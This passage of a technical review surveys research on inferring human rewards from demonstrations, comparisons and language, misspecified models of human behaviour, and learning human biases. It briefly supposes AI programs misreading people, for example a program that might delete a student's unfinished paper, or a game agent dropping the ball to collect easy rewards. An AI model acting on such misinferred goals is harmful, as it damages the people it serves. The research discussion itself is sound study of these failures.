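| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
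| Good demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

The mixture of comparisons and good demonstrations scored higher than demonstrations alone in two tasks and lower in two. Both gains were smaller than the uncertainty in the difference. The mixture scored much higher than comparisons alone in Cliff Walking and probably higher in Ant. So with a fixed budget, it was a sensible choice for a designer who didn't know which source would work better, but it had no reliable advantage over the better source. Brown and colleagues' conclusion that combining is "often beneficial" is slightly overstated. Giving half the budget to failed demonstrations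 badly hurt performance in the running and walking tasks, though it produced the best score in Cliff Walking.

LEOPARD beat the rival methods by much more. With the same mixture, it scored 5,650 in Half Cheetah, while the best rival scored 1,540. With good demonstrations only, it still scored 5,020 against 1,790, so most of its lead comes from how it learns rather than from combining sources. It also had the rankings of the demonstrations, which the rivals couldn't use.

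A fair budget is hard to define because half the comparisons and half the demonstrations may not take a person the same number of hours. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) instead used equal numbers of items, with 10,000 simulated items for each of six types of feedback in ten environments. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of features and comparisons of descriptions. Each type could produce competitive results on its own. The two types that used descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task.

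However, equal numbers of items don't contain equal amounts of information. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, while a rating from 1 to 10 can provide up to 3.3 bits. The descriptions had an even bigger advantage, because the simulation produced each one by grouping similar states and actions and reporting the group's average true reward. A real person couldn't do that 10,000 times, and perhaps not even once. Metz and colleagues also propose using all six types together, with a separate reward model for each, and consider their results a first strong sign that mixed feedback has potential.

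### Language that shows what matters

The sentence "keep off the rug" couldn't separate A from C in the room with the window, because it referred to the same detour under both. It would help if the program instead used it as a clue to which *features* matter. The rug penalty and the value of the view add up to 3, so if the sentence implies that the view doesn't matter, the rug penalty must be 3.

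Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use language in this way. Their robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. A large language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. These marks are the *mask*. Training then adds a penalty to the ordinary maximum-entropy objective:

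$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{IRL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E} \sum_{s} \sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\, \big| R(s^{(j)}) - R(s) \big|$$

Here m_j is 1 if the jth number is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to its jth number. If the instruction is about the laptop, a reward that changes when the table moves incurs a penalty.

In simulation, Hwang and colleagues tested how often the learned reward picked the better of two trajectories. The baseline received the same demonstrations and sentences, but used each sentence only as an extra input to the network. On average, it needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. Another version deleted the irrelevant numbers. It worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, because one mistake could delete a number the program needed.

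Demonstrations can clarify language too. If a person just says "Stay away", a language model compares her demonstration with the shortest path to infer what she was avoiding. Its clarified instruction was right 76% of the time. On new preferences, the full method with clarified instructions picked the better trajectory 21% more often than the baseline did with vague ones. That figure is probably too favourable, because the researchers ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate run, which they could identify only because they had the right answers.

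They also tested the method on a real robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations by two experts who guided the arm according to 50 assigned preferences. They then used each learned reward to choose a trajectory from a test set. The shortfall between the chosen trajectory and the best one was 45% smaller than the baseline's, or 59% smaller with perfect masks.

The baseline had all the same demonstrations and sentences, so these gains came from information the language model added. It had learned from other people's writing what an instruction about a laptop usually concerns. This is a modest example of the written record helping a program interpret behaviour, as Russell suggested it could.

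The method assumes that anything the instruction doesn't mention is irrelevant. A person who says "Stay away from the laptop" presumably doesn't want hot coffee near her face either, but the correct mask in this experiment marks her position as irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues could treat this mask as correct because they defined the preferences themselves.

The video reward models in the previous section also take a sentence and a clip as input, but the sentence only specifies the task, so the two aren't separate pieces of evidence about what a person wants.

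### What accounts for the gains

A second source may add data about something the first would eventually have revealed, cover situations the learner wouldn't otherwise have reached, or rule out reward functions that the first could never rule out. The theorem on combining sources guarantees the last of these benefits. Detecting each one requires a different experiment.

A combination of sources may do better than one source only because it provides more data. Holding the total amount of feedback fixed tests for this. When Brown and colleagues did so, combining sources lost most of its advantage over the better single source. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, questions alone eventually reached the same accuracy as questions combined with a demonstration. The demonstration saved time, but the result is no evidence that it provided information that the questions couldn't.

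Researchers can test the effect of coverage by changing which situations the feedback is about while keeping its kind and amount the same. Ibarz and colleagues tried something close to this when they asked for comparisons between pairs of the expert's own clips so that the reward model would cover more of the game, but it made no difference. Apparently, training the reward model on more of the game was not enough, and the program had to be able to reach those parts of the game itself.

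New information in the strict sense is the hardest to detect. One test is to keep adding feedback from the first source until the error in the reward stops falling, then add feedback from the second. If the error falls again, the second source has ruled out something that the first couldn't. A walk in the room without a window would pass this test for A and C. None of these experiments includes this test. Most of them deliberately use small amounts of feedback, which is realistic for robots but makes it hard to separate the benefit of new information from the benefit of more data.

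Testing the reward in a changed environment also helps, because reward functions that agree in training can differ there. Bıyık and colleagues moved the obstacle, and Hwang and colleagues used new arrangements of objects. Brown and colleagues scored each program in the same environment where it had learned, so they would not have noticed a wrong reward that happened to work there.

### Simulated people and real ones

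Most of these numbers come from simulated feedback, the only kind that Brown and colleagues and Metz and colleagues used. In several of the simulations, the artificial person chose according to the Boltzmann formula, and the program used the same formula to interpret her choices. This tests whether the method works if people choose this way, but it can't show whether they do. The studies with real people were small, with 15 participants, seven participants and two experts.

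Ibarz and colleagues repeated their Atari experiments on the combined method with human contractors instead of the artificial annotator. Results were similar in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of the pairs, which affected results considerably in Montezuma's Revenge but little in most other games. The researchers didn't test human comparisons without demonstrations, so their evidence that adding demonstrations to comparisons helps comes only from experiments with the artificial annotator.

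The contractors sometimes tried to teach the program through their answers. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the program became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips of the player hitting the ball, rather than clips of it scoring points. The program learned to drop the ball sometimes, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

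## When the sources disagree or are misread

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example of what can go wrong when a robot learns from two kinds of evidence. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but when she chooses for herself she almost always eats cake. A program that learns from her words may infer with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices infers just as confidently that she prefers cake. She may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better and choose cake in moments of weakness. It isn't clear what she really wants, but at least one of the programs is wrong despite its high confidence.

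The cause is misspecification, a mismatch between the observation model and how people actually produce the evidence. Every model of human behaviour is misspecified to some extent, so the important question is how much harm a given mismatch does.

### Why Bayes' rule doesn't notice

Suppose the person in the second rug room, the one without a window, says "keep off the rug" and then walks across it. Under A, where a rug tile has a penalty of 3, the detour is better by 1, so her sentence makes sense and her walk is a mistake. Under C, where she only ever cared about the view, crossing is better by 2, so her walk makes sense and her sentence is the mistake. A and C start out equally likely, and the program multiplies the probabilities of the two pieces of evidence as before:

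| | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this evidence under A | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Probability of this evidence under C | 0.10 | 0.00005 |
| Probability of A afterwards | 0.65 | 0.99 |

At β = 1 the program gives a sensible answer, that A is likely but not certain. At β = 5 it gives A a probability close to 1, although the probability of this evidence under A was only 0.007. This can happen because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, even if every hypothesis fits the evidence very badly.

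So a program that assumes people are very reliable becomes *more* certain when they contradict themselves. A requires a smaller mistake than C, and the odds in favour of A grow roughly as e^β. Ghosal and colleagues prove a related general result, that once a person has made a mistake, the probability of that choice under her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If C is true, and she says "keep off the rug" only because her mother always said it, the program at β = 5 gives C almost no probability.

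More evidence makes this worse. If she says the same thing and crosses the rug every day for ten days, the odds for A reach about 530 to one even at β = 1. Under A, the probability of ten such days in a row is about 1 in 12 million.

A program could catch the problem by also checking how well its best hypothesis fits. At β = 5, A predicts that a person's sentence and walk will conflict about 1.3% of the time. If they conflict in a third of households, the model is wrong somewhere. But this check doesn't show whether the program has misread the sentences or the walks.

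### Looking for behaviour in between

Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't try to decide which source is right. Their method starts with two inferred reward functions that conflict and produces a spread of reward functions that the robot should take seriously. They have in mind a robot that must act now but can learn more later, so it needs to know what to ask about and which irreversible actions to put off. They set four requirements for the spread:

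1. It should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, since each source may be wrong about different features. If the sources differ on ten features, there are 1,024 of these.
2. It should include the trade-offs in between. Suppose Alice can fly for $1 in 9 hours, $2 in 5 hours, $6 in 2 hours or $9 in 1 hour. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually booked cheap ones. If an hour is worth $2 to her, the 2-hour flight is best, although neither source alone would lead the robot to choose it.
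3. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the spread should lead to it too. A household robot shouldn't have to ask whether to use soap on the dishes when both sources already imply that it should.
4. The behaviours that the two sources recommend should be about equally common in the spread, so that neither drowns out the other.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), looks for compromises in behaviour instead of averaging the weights. To produce one reward function, it does the following:

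1. Pick a share b at random, between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a batch of trajectories, with a share b from an agent that pursues the first reward function and the rest from an agent that pursues the second.
3. Run maximum causal entropy IRL on the whole batch, as if one person had produced it.

Repeating this many times gives the spread. IRL of this kind matches feature counts, so each reward function θ in the spread leads to behaviour with the counts

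$$\mu(\theta) = b\,\mu(\theta_1) + (1-b)\,\mu(\theta_2)$$

Suppose the person's words imply a rug penalty of 3 and her walks imply a penalty of 0. In the room without a window, with β = 1, she would take the detour 73% of the time if the penalty were 3 and 12% of the time if it were 0. An even mixture of the two reward functions produces detours on about 43% of walks, which fits a penalty of about 1.7. If nine-tenths of the walks come from the first reward function, the fitted penalty is 2.7, and if one-tenth do, it is 0.5. These values fall on both sides of 2, the penalty above which the detour is worth taking, so the robot stays unsure and has good reason to ask her. Multiplying the probabilities at β = 5 would have left it almost certain.

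Krasheninnikov and colleagues also prove that following any reward function in the spread earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two original functions. They call this the best possible bound, but it is not very reassuring if the program has badly misread one of the sources. The bound also applies only in the environment where the method ran its simulations.

### Caution and usefulness

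MIRD meets the third requirement in its strictest form. If the two sources lead to the same count for a feature, every reward function in the spread leads to that count too. MIRD also meets the fourth requirement, but not the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, draws its simulated trajectories from all the combinations of weights in the first requirement. It meets the first, second and fourth requirements, but only the weakest form of the third, which applies when all those combinations lead to the same behaviour.

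The researchers compared both versions with five simpler methods in a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and it can't reverse any of these steps. Its planner discourages actions that would leave the robot unable to satisfy a reward function in the spread.

In one test, two sources both give pasta a value of 1, but the first gives cake 3 and toast 0, while the second gives cake 0 and toast 3. MIRD makes dough, which keeps both cake and toast possible. MIRD-IF leaves the flour unused because both 3s could be wrong, in which case pasta would be best.

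Krasheninnikov and colleagues count each result as a success under one requirement and a failure under another. A robot that won't touch the flour is too cautious to be useful if we trust that at least one source is right about what to cook. But if the sources can be wrong about each feature separately, a robot that makes dough has given up an option it might need. The choice between the two methods depends on how people produce the evidence, which was uncertain to begin with.

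Too much doubt can stop a robot from doing even what both sources support. In another test, a program inferred from a cake already in the kitchen that somebody liked cake a little (a weight of about 0.1). The second source, which the researchers set by hand, gave cake a weight of 1. With six of the seven methods, the robot made another cake. The seventh treated both weights as noisy measurements with Gaussian errors, which left about a 22% chance that the person disliked cake, so the robot never baked one.

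The researchers then made the two sources' rewards unequal. One assigned toast a reward of 1, and the other assigned cake a reward between 0.01 and 0.7. An agent using the sum of the two reward functions always made toast. Agents using MIRD or MIRD-IF were the least likely to make toast, although they sometimes did nothing instead of making dough.

These tests show how the methods behave, but they provide little evidence that MIRD would help with a real person like Alice. The researchers set most of the conflicting reward functions by hand, and no people took part. They also didn't test whether the spread helps a robot ask better questions, which is one of its two main purposes. MIRD has to run IRL for every reward function it produces, which they acknowledge could be far too slow in a realistic environment.

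### Options that the person never considered

A program can also misread a source because it is wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. She doesn't notice a cheaper packet that has more peanuts but dull packaging. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Because she had only one option, her choice has a probability of 1 under every reward function, so the robot can't learn from it which packet she would prefer.

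Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person picked the best route from the set she was considering, and a robot interpreted her choice using a different set. They measured regret, which here means the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew her real options. Each row averages 24 runs:

| Options the robot assumed | Had she considered the best option? | Average regret |
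|---|---|---|
| Too few | yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | yes | −0.04 |
| Some extra and some missing | yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | no | 0.23 |
| Some extra and some missing | no | 2.06 |

A negative number means that the error helped. In the first two rows, the errors cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that they must cancel on average if each mix-up is as likely as its reverse and the person would choose the same thing from either set. Real errors probably don't balance. People overlook things, so a robot with the shop's stock list will nearly always assume they considered more options than they did.

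The average in the last row comes from a few large regrets, the highest being 24.7. The median regret was zero in every row. Large regrets occur when the person picks the best of her own options, but that option is the worst of those the robot assumes she had. In the rug example, suppose she thinks the side door is locked and she can reach the kitchen only by 8-step routes that cross either three or four rug tiles. She sensibly takes the route with three. The robot knows that the side door is open and that a 4-step route through it avoids the rug completely, but it doesn't know about the route with four tiles. If the robot compares a penalty of 3 per tile with a *bonus* of 3 per tile, at β = 1, it will favour the bonus by about 440,000 to one.

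Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic error. The person considers only routes that end at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an end. The robot treated reaching the goal as one feature among several, so it assumed that she had also considered routes that end elsewhere. This small difference led to a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume a large choice set, because this makes the disasters in the last row less likely. This is reasonable advice on average, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where assuming too many options caused the error. It also removes a useful warning. If the person chooses something outside the robot's assumed set, the robot can detect that the set is wrong and switch to a safe default, but people will almost never choose something outside a very large set. The experiments also mostly drew the sets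 at random, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that real human options don't work like that.

### Which errors a model can survive

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the problem more generally. Let f be the program's model of how a person's reward function leads to behaviour, and let g be how it really does. With unlimited data, the program settles on a reward function R_h that satisfies

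$$f(R_h) = g(R^{*})$$

where R* is her true reward function. If f and g differ, R_h may be wrong. Skalse and Abate say that the model is robust to the error if R_h is always equivalent to R*. They use two standards of equivalence: the two reward functions must have the same best policies, or, more strictly, they must rank all policies in the same order.

| The program assumes that she is | Errors it survives if only the best policies matter | Errors it survives if the whole ranking matters |
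|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if in each state she takes the best action most often and each other action sometimes | a wrong β |
| Maximising reward plus a bonus for varied actions (maximum causal entropy) | a wrong weight on the bonus, and others that are hard to describe simply | a wrong weight on the bonus |

This is a strong argument for the Boltzmann model over perfect optimality. People don't have to make mistakes at exactly the rates in the formula, as long as they do the best thing more often than anything else. But if Alice really wants toast, she fails even this condition, because she picks the worse option most of the time.

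The theorem concerns one source with unlimited data, and a program that is free to change the size of every reward. Under those conditions, a wrong β changes only the scale of the reward function. The conflict between the sentence and the walk involved two sources, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and a wrong β caused much more trouble there.

None of that helps when the program must choose between A and C, or when sentences and walks have different values of β. It doesn't quite apply to the ordinary rug example either, because the reward for a step is fixed at −1. If the true penalty for a rug tile is 3 and she takes the detour on 73% of days, a program that assumes β = 5 will infer a penalty of 2.2. The program would then cross two rug tiles to save 5 steps, although she would rather walk round.

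No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about where actions lead. A program that mistakes an impatient person for a patient one may conclude from her short routes that she dislikes walking, and a helpful robot might then drive her everywhere. Similarly, suppose the person with muddy shoes minds only stains, with a penalty of 6 each, and half of her crossings leave one. If the program assumes that only a tenth do, it must infer a penalty of 30 per stain to explain the same behaviour.

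In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct decisions, as they had supposed it would in the 2022 paper. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the two are almost unrelated. The same is true of an arbitrarily small error about where actions lead.

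These are worst cases, and they rely on reward functions like those in the doormat example, with huge bonuses and penalties that nearly cancel. If the program allows only a penalty for stains and uses a risk of 45% instead of 50%, it infers a penalty of 6.7 instead of 6, which is a harmless error. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the worst results. But then the designer has to be sure that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward function, and this one would exclude the reward function of somebody who also minds crossing when it leaves no stain.

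A third result in the 2024 paper is probably the least important in practice, though it sounds the most alarming. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can lead the program to a reward function with almost the opposite ranking. For example, at β = 1, a person who prefers the detour by 0.01 takes it on 50.25% of days, and one who prefers crossing by 0.01 takes the detour on 49.75%. An observer could easily confuse the two, but neither person would lose much if a robot made this mistake. In their longer account of this work, Skalse and Abate note that the proof only shows this problem for reward functions close to one that is zero everywhere, and they suggest excluding such weak preferences.

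Simulations by Ghosal and colleagues give a less extreme picture than the theorems because they measure how much reward a robot loses in typical cases. The researchers gave simulated people biases that the program didn't know about, then compared a fitted β with the default of 1. One bias was short-sightedness, which they created by changing the discount factor. No standard model is guaranteed to be robust to this kind of error, but fitting β clearly reduced the loss. Fitting also helped with people who attended mostly to the most intense moments, but not with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

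Even where fitting β helped, the program often did much worse than one that was given the real bias. With extreme short-sightedness, every reward function the researchers tried explained the behaviour about equally well, so no value of β could help the program find the right one.

### When the sources agree

Skalse and Abate suggest that combining IRL with other sources of data may make it more reliable. This works if the sources go wrong in different ways, because conflicts between them then reveal a problem. But two sources that share a bias can agree on a wrong answer.

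In the earlier example of the household with a treasured rug, letters and diaries over-reported crossings by a factor of 50, so a program that read them inferred a rug penalty of 2.7 instead of 6.6. People who film the household may also find crossings more interesting, perhaps because somebody is running or carrying something. If films over-report crossings by the same factor, a program that watches them also infers 2.7. The two programs then agree on the wrong penalty, and more letters and films will reduce their uncertainty without correcting the error.

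Agreement between independent sources is good evidence. If each source is wrong about a yes-or-no question 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong when they agree is only 1.2%. If they always make the same errors, the chance is still 10%. The program cannot distinguish these cases from the agreement alone. Novels and films often share authors, plots and audiences, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If one language model interprets both the letters and the films, its misreadings are another source of shared error.

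MIRD does not protect against an error that its two inputs share, because it can only use differences between them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their third requirement has this problem, since the more a method relies on what both sources support, the less it can recover if both are wrong. Of their seven methods, only the Gaussian one leaves much uncertainty after the sources agree. That uncertainty stopped it from baking a cake that both sources favoured, but it would be justified if both sources were wrong.

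A third source with a different bias could expose the error. At a penalty of 2.7, the household would cross the rug on about a third of its trips. After ten years the rug should have a worn path across it, so one that still looks new would contradict both the letters and the films.

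## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

One player usually loses a chess game, but, as Russell points out, "not on purpose". A program that read the loser's wishes directly from his moves would infer that he wanted to be checkmated. To infer his wishes correctly, it needs a model of his *planner*, the process that turns his reward function into behaviour, including its biases and errors. Russell expects that robots will need much better models of how people think to learn from irrational behaviour.

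It would be convenient if a program could learn the planner from the same behaviour as the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't, even if it knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Behaviour shows only the combined result of the planner and the reward function, and for any reward function at all, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. These four explanations fit the chess player's moves equally well:

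| What he wants | How he chooses his moves | What a helpful robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| To win | He looks for moves that help him win, and sometimes blunders | Point out his blunders |
| To lose | He looks for moves that stop him losing, and sometimes slips | Help him lose sooner |
| Nothing | He makes these moves whatever he wants | Anything |
| To make exactly these moves | He always does what he wants | Leave him alone |

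In symbols, let R be the reward function of a player who wants to win, p his error-prone planner, and π his policy. Then

$$p(R) = (-p)(-R) = p_{\pi}(0) = \pi$$

Here −p is a planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so the two minus signs cancel. The planner p_π produces the policy π for every reward function, including one that is zero everywhere.

The Boltzmann formula has the same problem. It contains β only as a multiplier of the return, so a person with β = −1 and the reward function −R behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and the reward function R. IRL programs avoid the reversed explanation by assuming that β is positive, which is sensible but isn't learned from the data.

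More environments don't help either. A second room could separate A from C, but the reversed explanation makes the same predictions as the ordinary one in every room and every game. Confusing these two explanations also does much more harm than potential shaping, which leaves the best plan unchanged, because a robot that gets the sign of the reward wrong will look for the worst plan. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that a robot that knows nothing about the true reward function has no safe policy. Whatever it does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half the most that any policy could lose under any reward function.

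### Why simplicity doesn't help

The first explanation of the chess player sounds reasonable, and the others seem contrived. Scientists usually avoid contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would work here, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Suppose the shortest program that plays exactly as the loser does is a million bits long. Any explanation of his play must reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than that. The explanation that he makes these moves regardless of what he wants needs the same million bits plus a brief instruction to ignore the reward function, so it is among the simplest. The same is true of the explanation that he wants to make exactly these moves. The explanation that he wants to lose adds only two minus signs to the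 reasonable explanation, so those two are about equally simple.

The reasonable explanation is probably longer than the simplest ones, because it must also specify which moves were mistakes and how serious they were. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person's mistakes would have to include such details. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if describing the mistakes takes 20 extra bits, the prior makes the reasonable explanation about a million times less likely than the contrived ones.

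Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about extra length only as a conjecture, but even if it is false, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the reasonable one. The results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest. They therefore assume a language that can express basic operations, such as adding a minus sign, in a few symbols. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

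The theorem is less damaging to IRL than it may sound, because nobody uses a program that considers such a wide range of planners. It does show that a program can't learn what counts as a mistake from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to the philosopher David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

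### Better predictions are not enough

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on the website Arbital. He imagines a program with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The program only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considers it still unsolved.

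Christiano calls the model of people's errors "the main affair" because machine learning normally rewards accurate prediction, and a perfect prediction of a person's behaviour includes all the mistakes. A program that predicts every move of a losing chess player can lose exactly as he does. To play better on his behalf, it needs a model of his errors to identify which habits to drop.

In an essay on wrong models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans show that a model that is wrong about what a person wants can predict her behaviour better than one that is right. Suppose she does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes her goal could be right every day, but if small errors elsewhere in it make it wrong on two days, it scores worse than the first model. Steinhardt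 and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions that matter most for the reward function, such as the one about day 100. That would help, but somebody has to know which predictions those are.

Christiano accepts that simple models of human error work well enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks a full model of human imperfection would be no easier to write than a full model of human behaviour. But even an incomplete model of people's mistakes may be useful. Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study in which the errors in the inferred reward shrank as the model of behaviour improved.

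### Modelling known biases

Psychologists have described many human biases, and a program can include them in its observation model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In one example, a woman sets out for a vegetarian café, comes to a doughnut shop just before she gets there, and goes in. An ordinary IRL program would count this as evidence that she prefers doughnuts and treat her odd route as noise.

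Evans and colleagues' program uses Bayes' rule to compare many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how randomly they choose and how they discount the future. For example, a woman might set out for a café but end up at a doughnut shop. She may be naïve about her own impatience, like someone who buys a gym membership and never exercises. If so, she must like the café more than the doughnut shop, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not very much more, or she would have resisted the doughnuts.

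The program can therefore infer that a person prefers something they choose less often. Evans and colleagues gave it three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café, and it estimated a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. When they asked 50 people the same question, 27 said the café. This nearly even split is stronger evidence that the question is hard than that the program is right.

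Other evidence about the person made a large difference. After seeing her choose the café on earlier walks, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation for her unusual routes. People who hadn't seen those walks more often suggested that she preferred that particular doughnut shop or didn't know a closer one was open.

These experiments are also limited because agreement with human judgement shows only that the program's normative assumptions about temptation match people's, not that those assumptions are true. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard.

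Leaving a bias out of a model of human behaviour can lead to confident mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans simulate somebody who has nine days to write a paper, which is a tedious job, and does it on the last day. A rational person would write it at once or never, since waiting gains nothing. After six days without any work, a standard model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she writes it, the model attributes her behaviour mostly to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

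Including the wrong bias can be worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A program that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. It could then delete the unfinished paper so that he can enjoy writing it again.

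A person's bias can make their behaviour more informative if the program accounts for it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her choice doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimistic person ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward, so a program that accounts for her optimism can infer her preference.

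### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

A program could instead learn how people make mistakes by watching them pursue a known aim. Chess is a good case because the rules define winning. Shah and colleagues tested this idea with 12 kinds of simulated person on small grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some were too confident or too cautious about the risk of slipping into a bad square. Half of the 12 kinds also made random mistakes.

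Their method has two steps. A neural network first learns from 7,000 examples with known rewards how a person turns a map and a reward function into behaviour. The program then looks at 1,000 further examples from the same person, and searches for the rewards that would make the network reproduce that behaviour. Shah and colleagues compared this with other ways of training the network, measuring how much of the available reward a robot earned by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function:

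| How the program models the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Starts by assuming near-perfect planning, then learns planner and rewards together | 85–86% |
| Assumes Boltzmann-rational choices | 79.7% |
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A program with no starting assumption about the planner has no basis for choosing the true rewards over their opposites, and the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Yet it predicted behaviour better than any other method. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 62% for the program that had learned from known rewards. This is strong evidence for Christiano's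 claim that accurate prediction doesn't lead to the right reward function.

Using a neural network to imitate planning also lowers performance. When the person was a perfect planner, an exact planning algorithm earned 98% of the maximum and the learned network earned 87%. This 11-point loss is about the same size as the 10-point gain from learning biases instead of using the Boltzmann assumption, although Shah and colleagues say the loss dwarfs the gain. But the exact algorithm earned only 9% when the otherwise perfect planner made Boltzmann-style mistakes.

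All the people in these experiments were simulated, and each kind made the same sort of mistake on every grid. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people are probably less consistent. A chess player's blunders may help predict how he will blunder in his next game, but they are unlikely to explain why he keeps putting off going to the dentist. Even in chess, we know the reward only if we assume that the player is trying to win. That is usually true, but a father playing his six-year-old may well lose on purpose.

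### Separating beliefs from preferences

Some apparent mistakes are good decisions based on bad information. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of somebody who walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she likes going for walks.

Her choices alone can't settle this. Suppose walking to the café has a utility of −2, a drink there is worth v to her, and she thinks the café is open with probability q. Going is then worth qv − 2. If she goes on 73% of days and β is 1, qv − 2 must equal 1, so qv is 3. She may be certain the café is open and value the drink at 3, or she may think there is a 30% chance it is open and value the drink at 10. If having a robot bring her a drink has a utility of −5, not counting the drink itself, the robot should do so only in the second case.

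Separate evidence about her beliefs would settle the matter. If she says before leaving that there is a 30% chance the café is open, then v is 10. Dynamic discrete choice, the economists' counterpart of IRL, is well suited to using such evidence because its models already separate beliefs from rewards. Rawat and Rust describe the aim of both fields as inferring the preferences of people who maximise their expected reward given their beliefs. An economist who has measured people's beliefs can put them into the model and estimate only the rewards.

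The same action can support opposite reward functions, depending on what the person believes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand that only four tens could beat. Her opponent has been betting confidently, and she calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think she will probably win, given the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think he holds the tens because he seems confident. The call fits either motive, but knowing who she thought was winning would tell us which one she had.

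Measuring a person's beliefs helps show what she wants only if she acts sensibly on them. A procrastinator knows exactly when the deadline is, so measuring her beliefs wouldn't explain why she waits. Measuring beliefs also can't rule out that a person wants the opposite of what she seems to want and is bad at getting it. A poker player who calls when she thinks she is winning may want to lose and be choosing badly.

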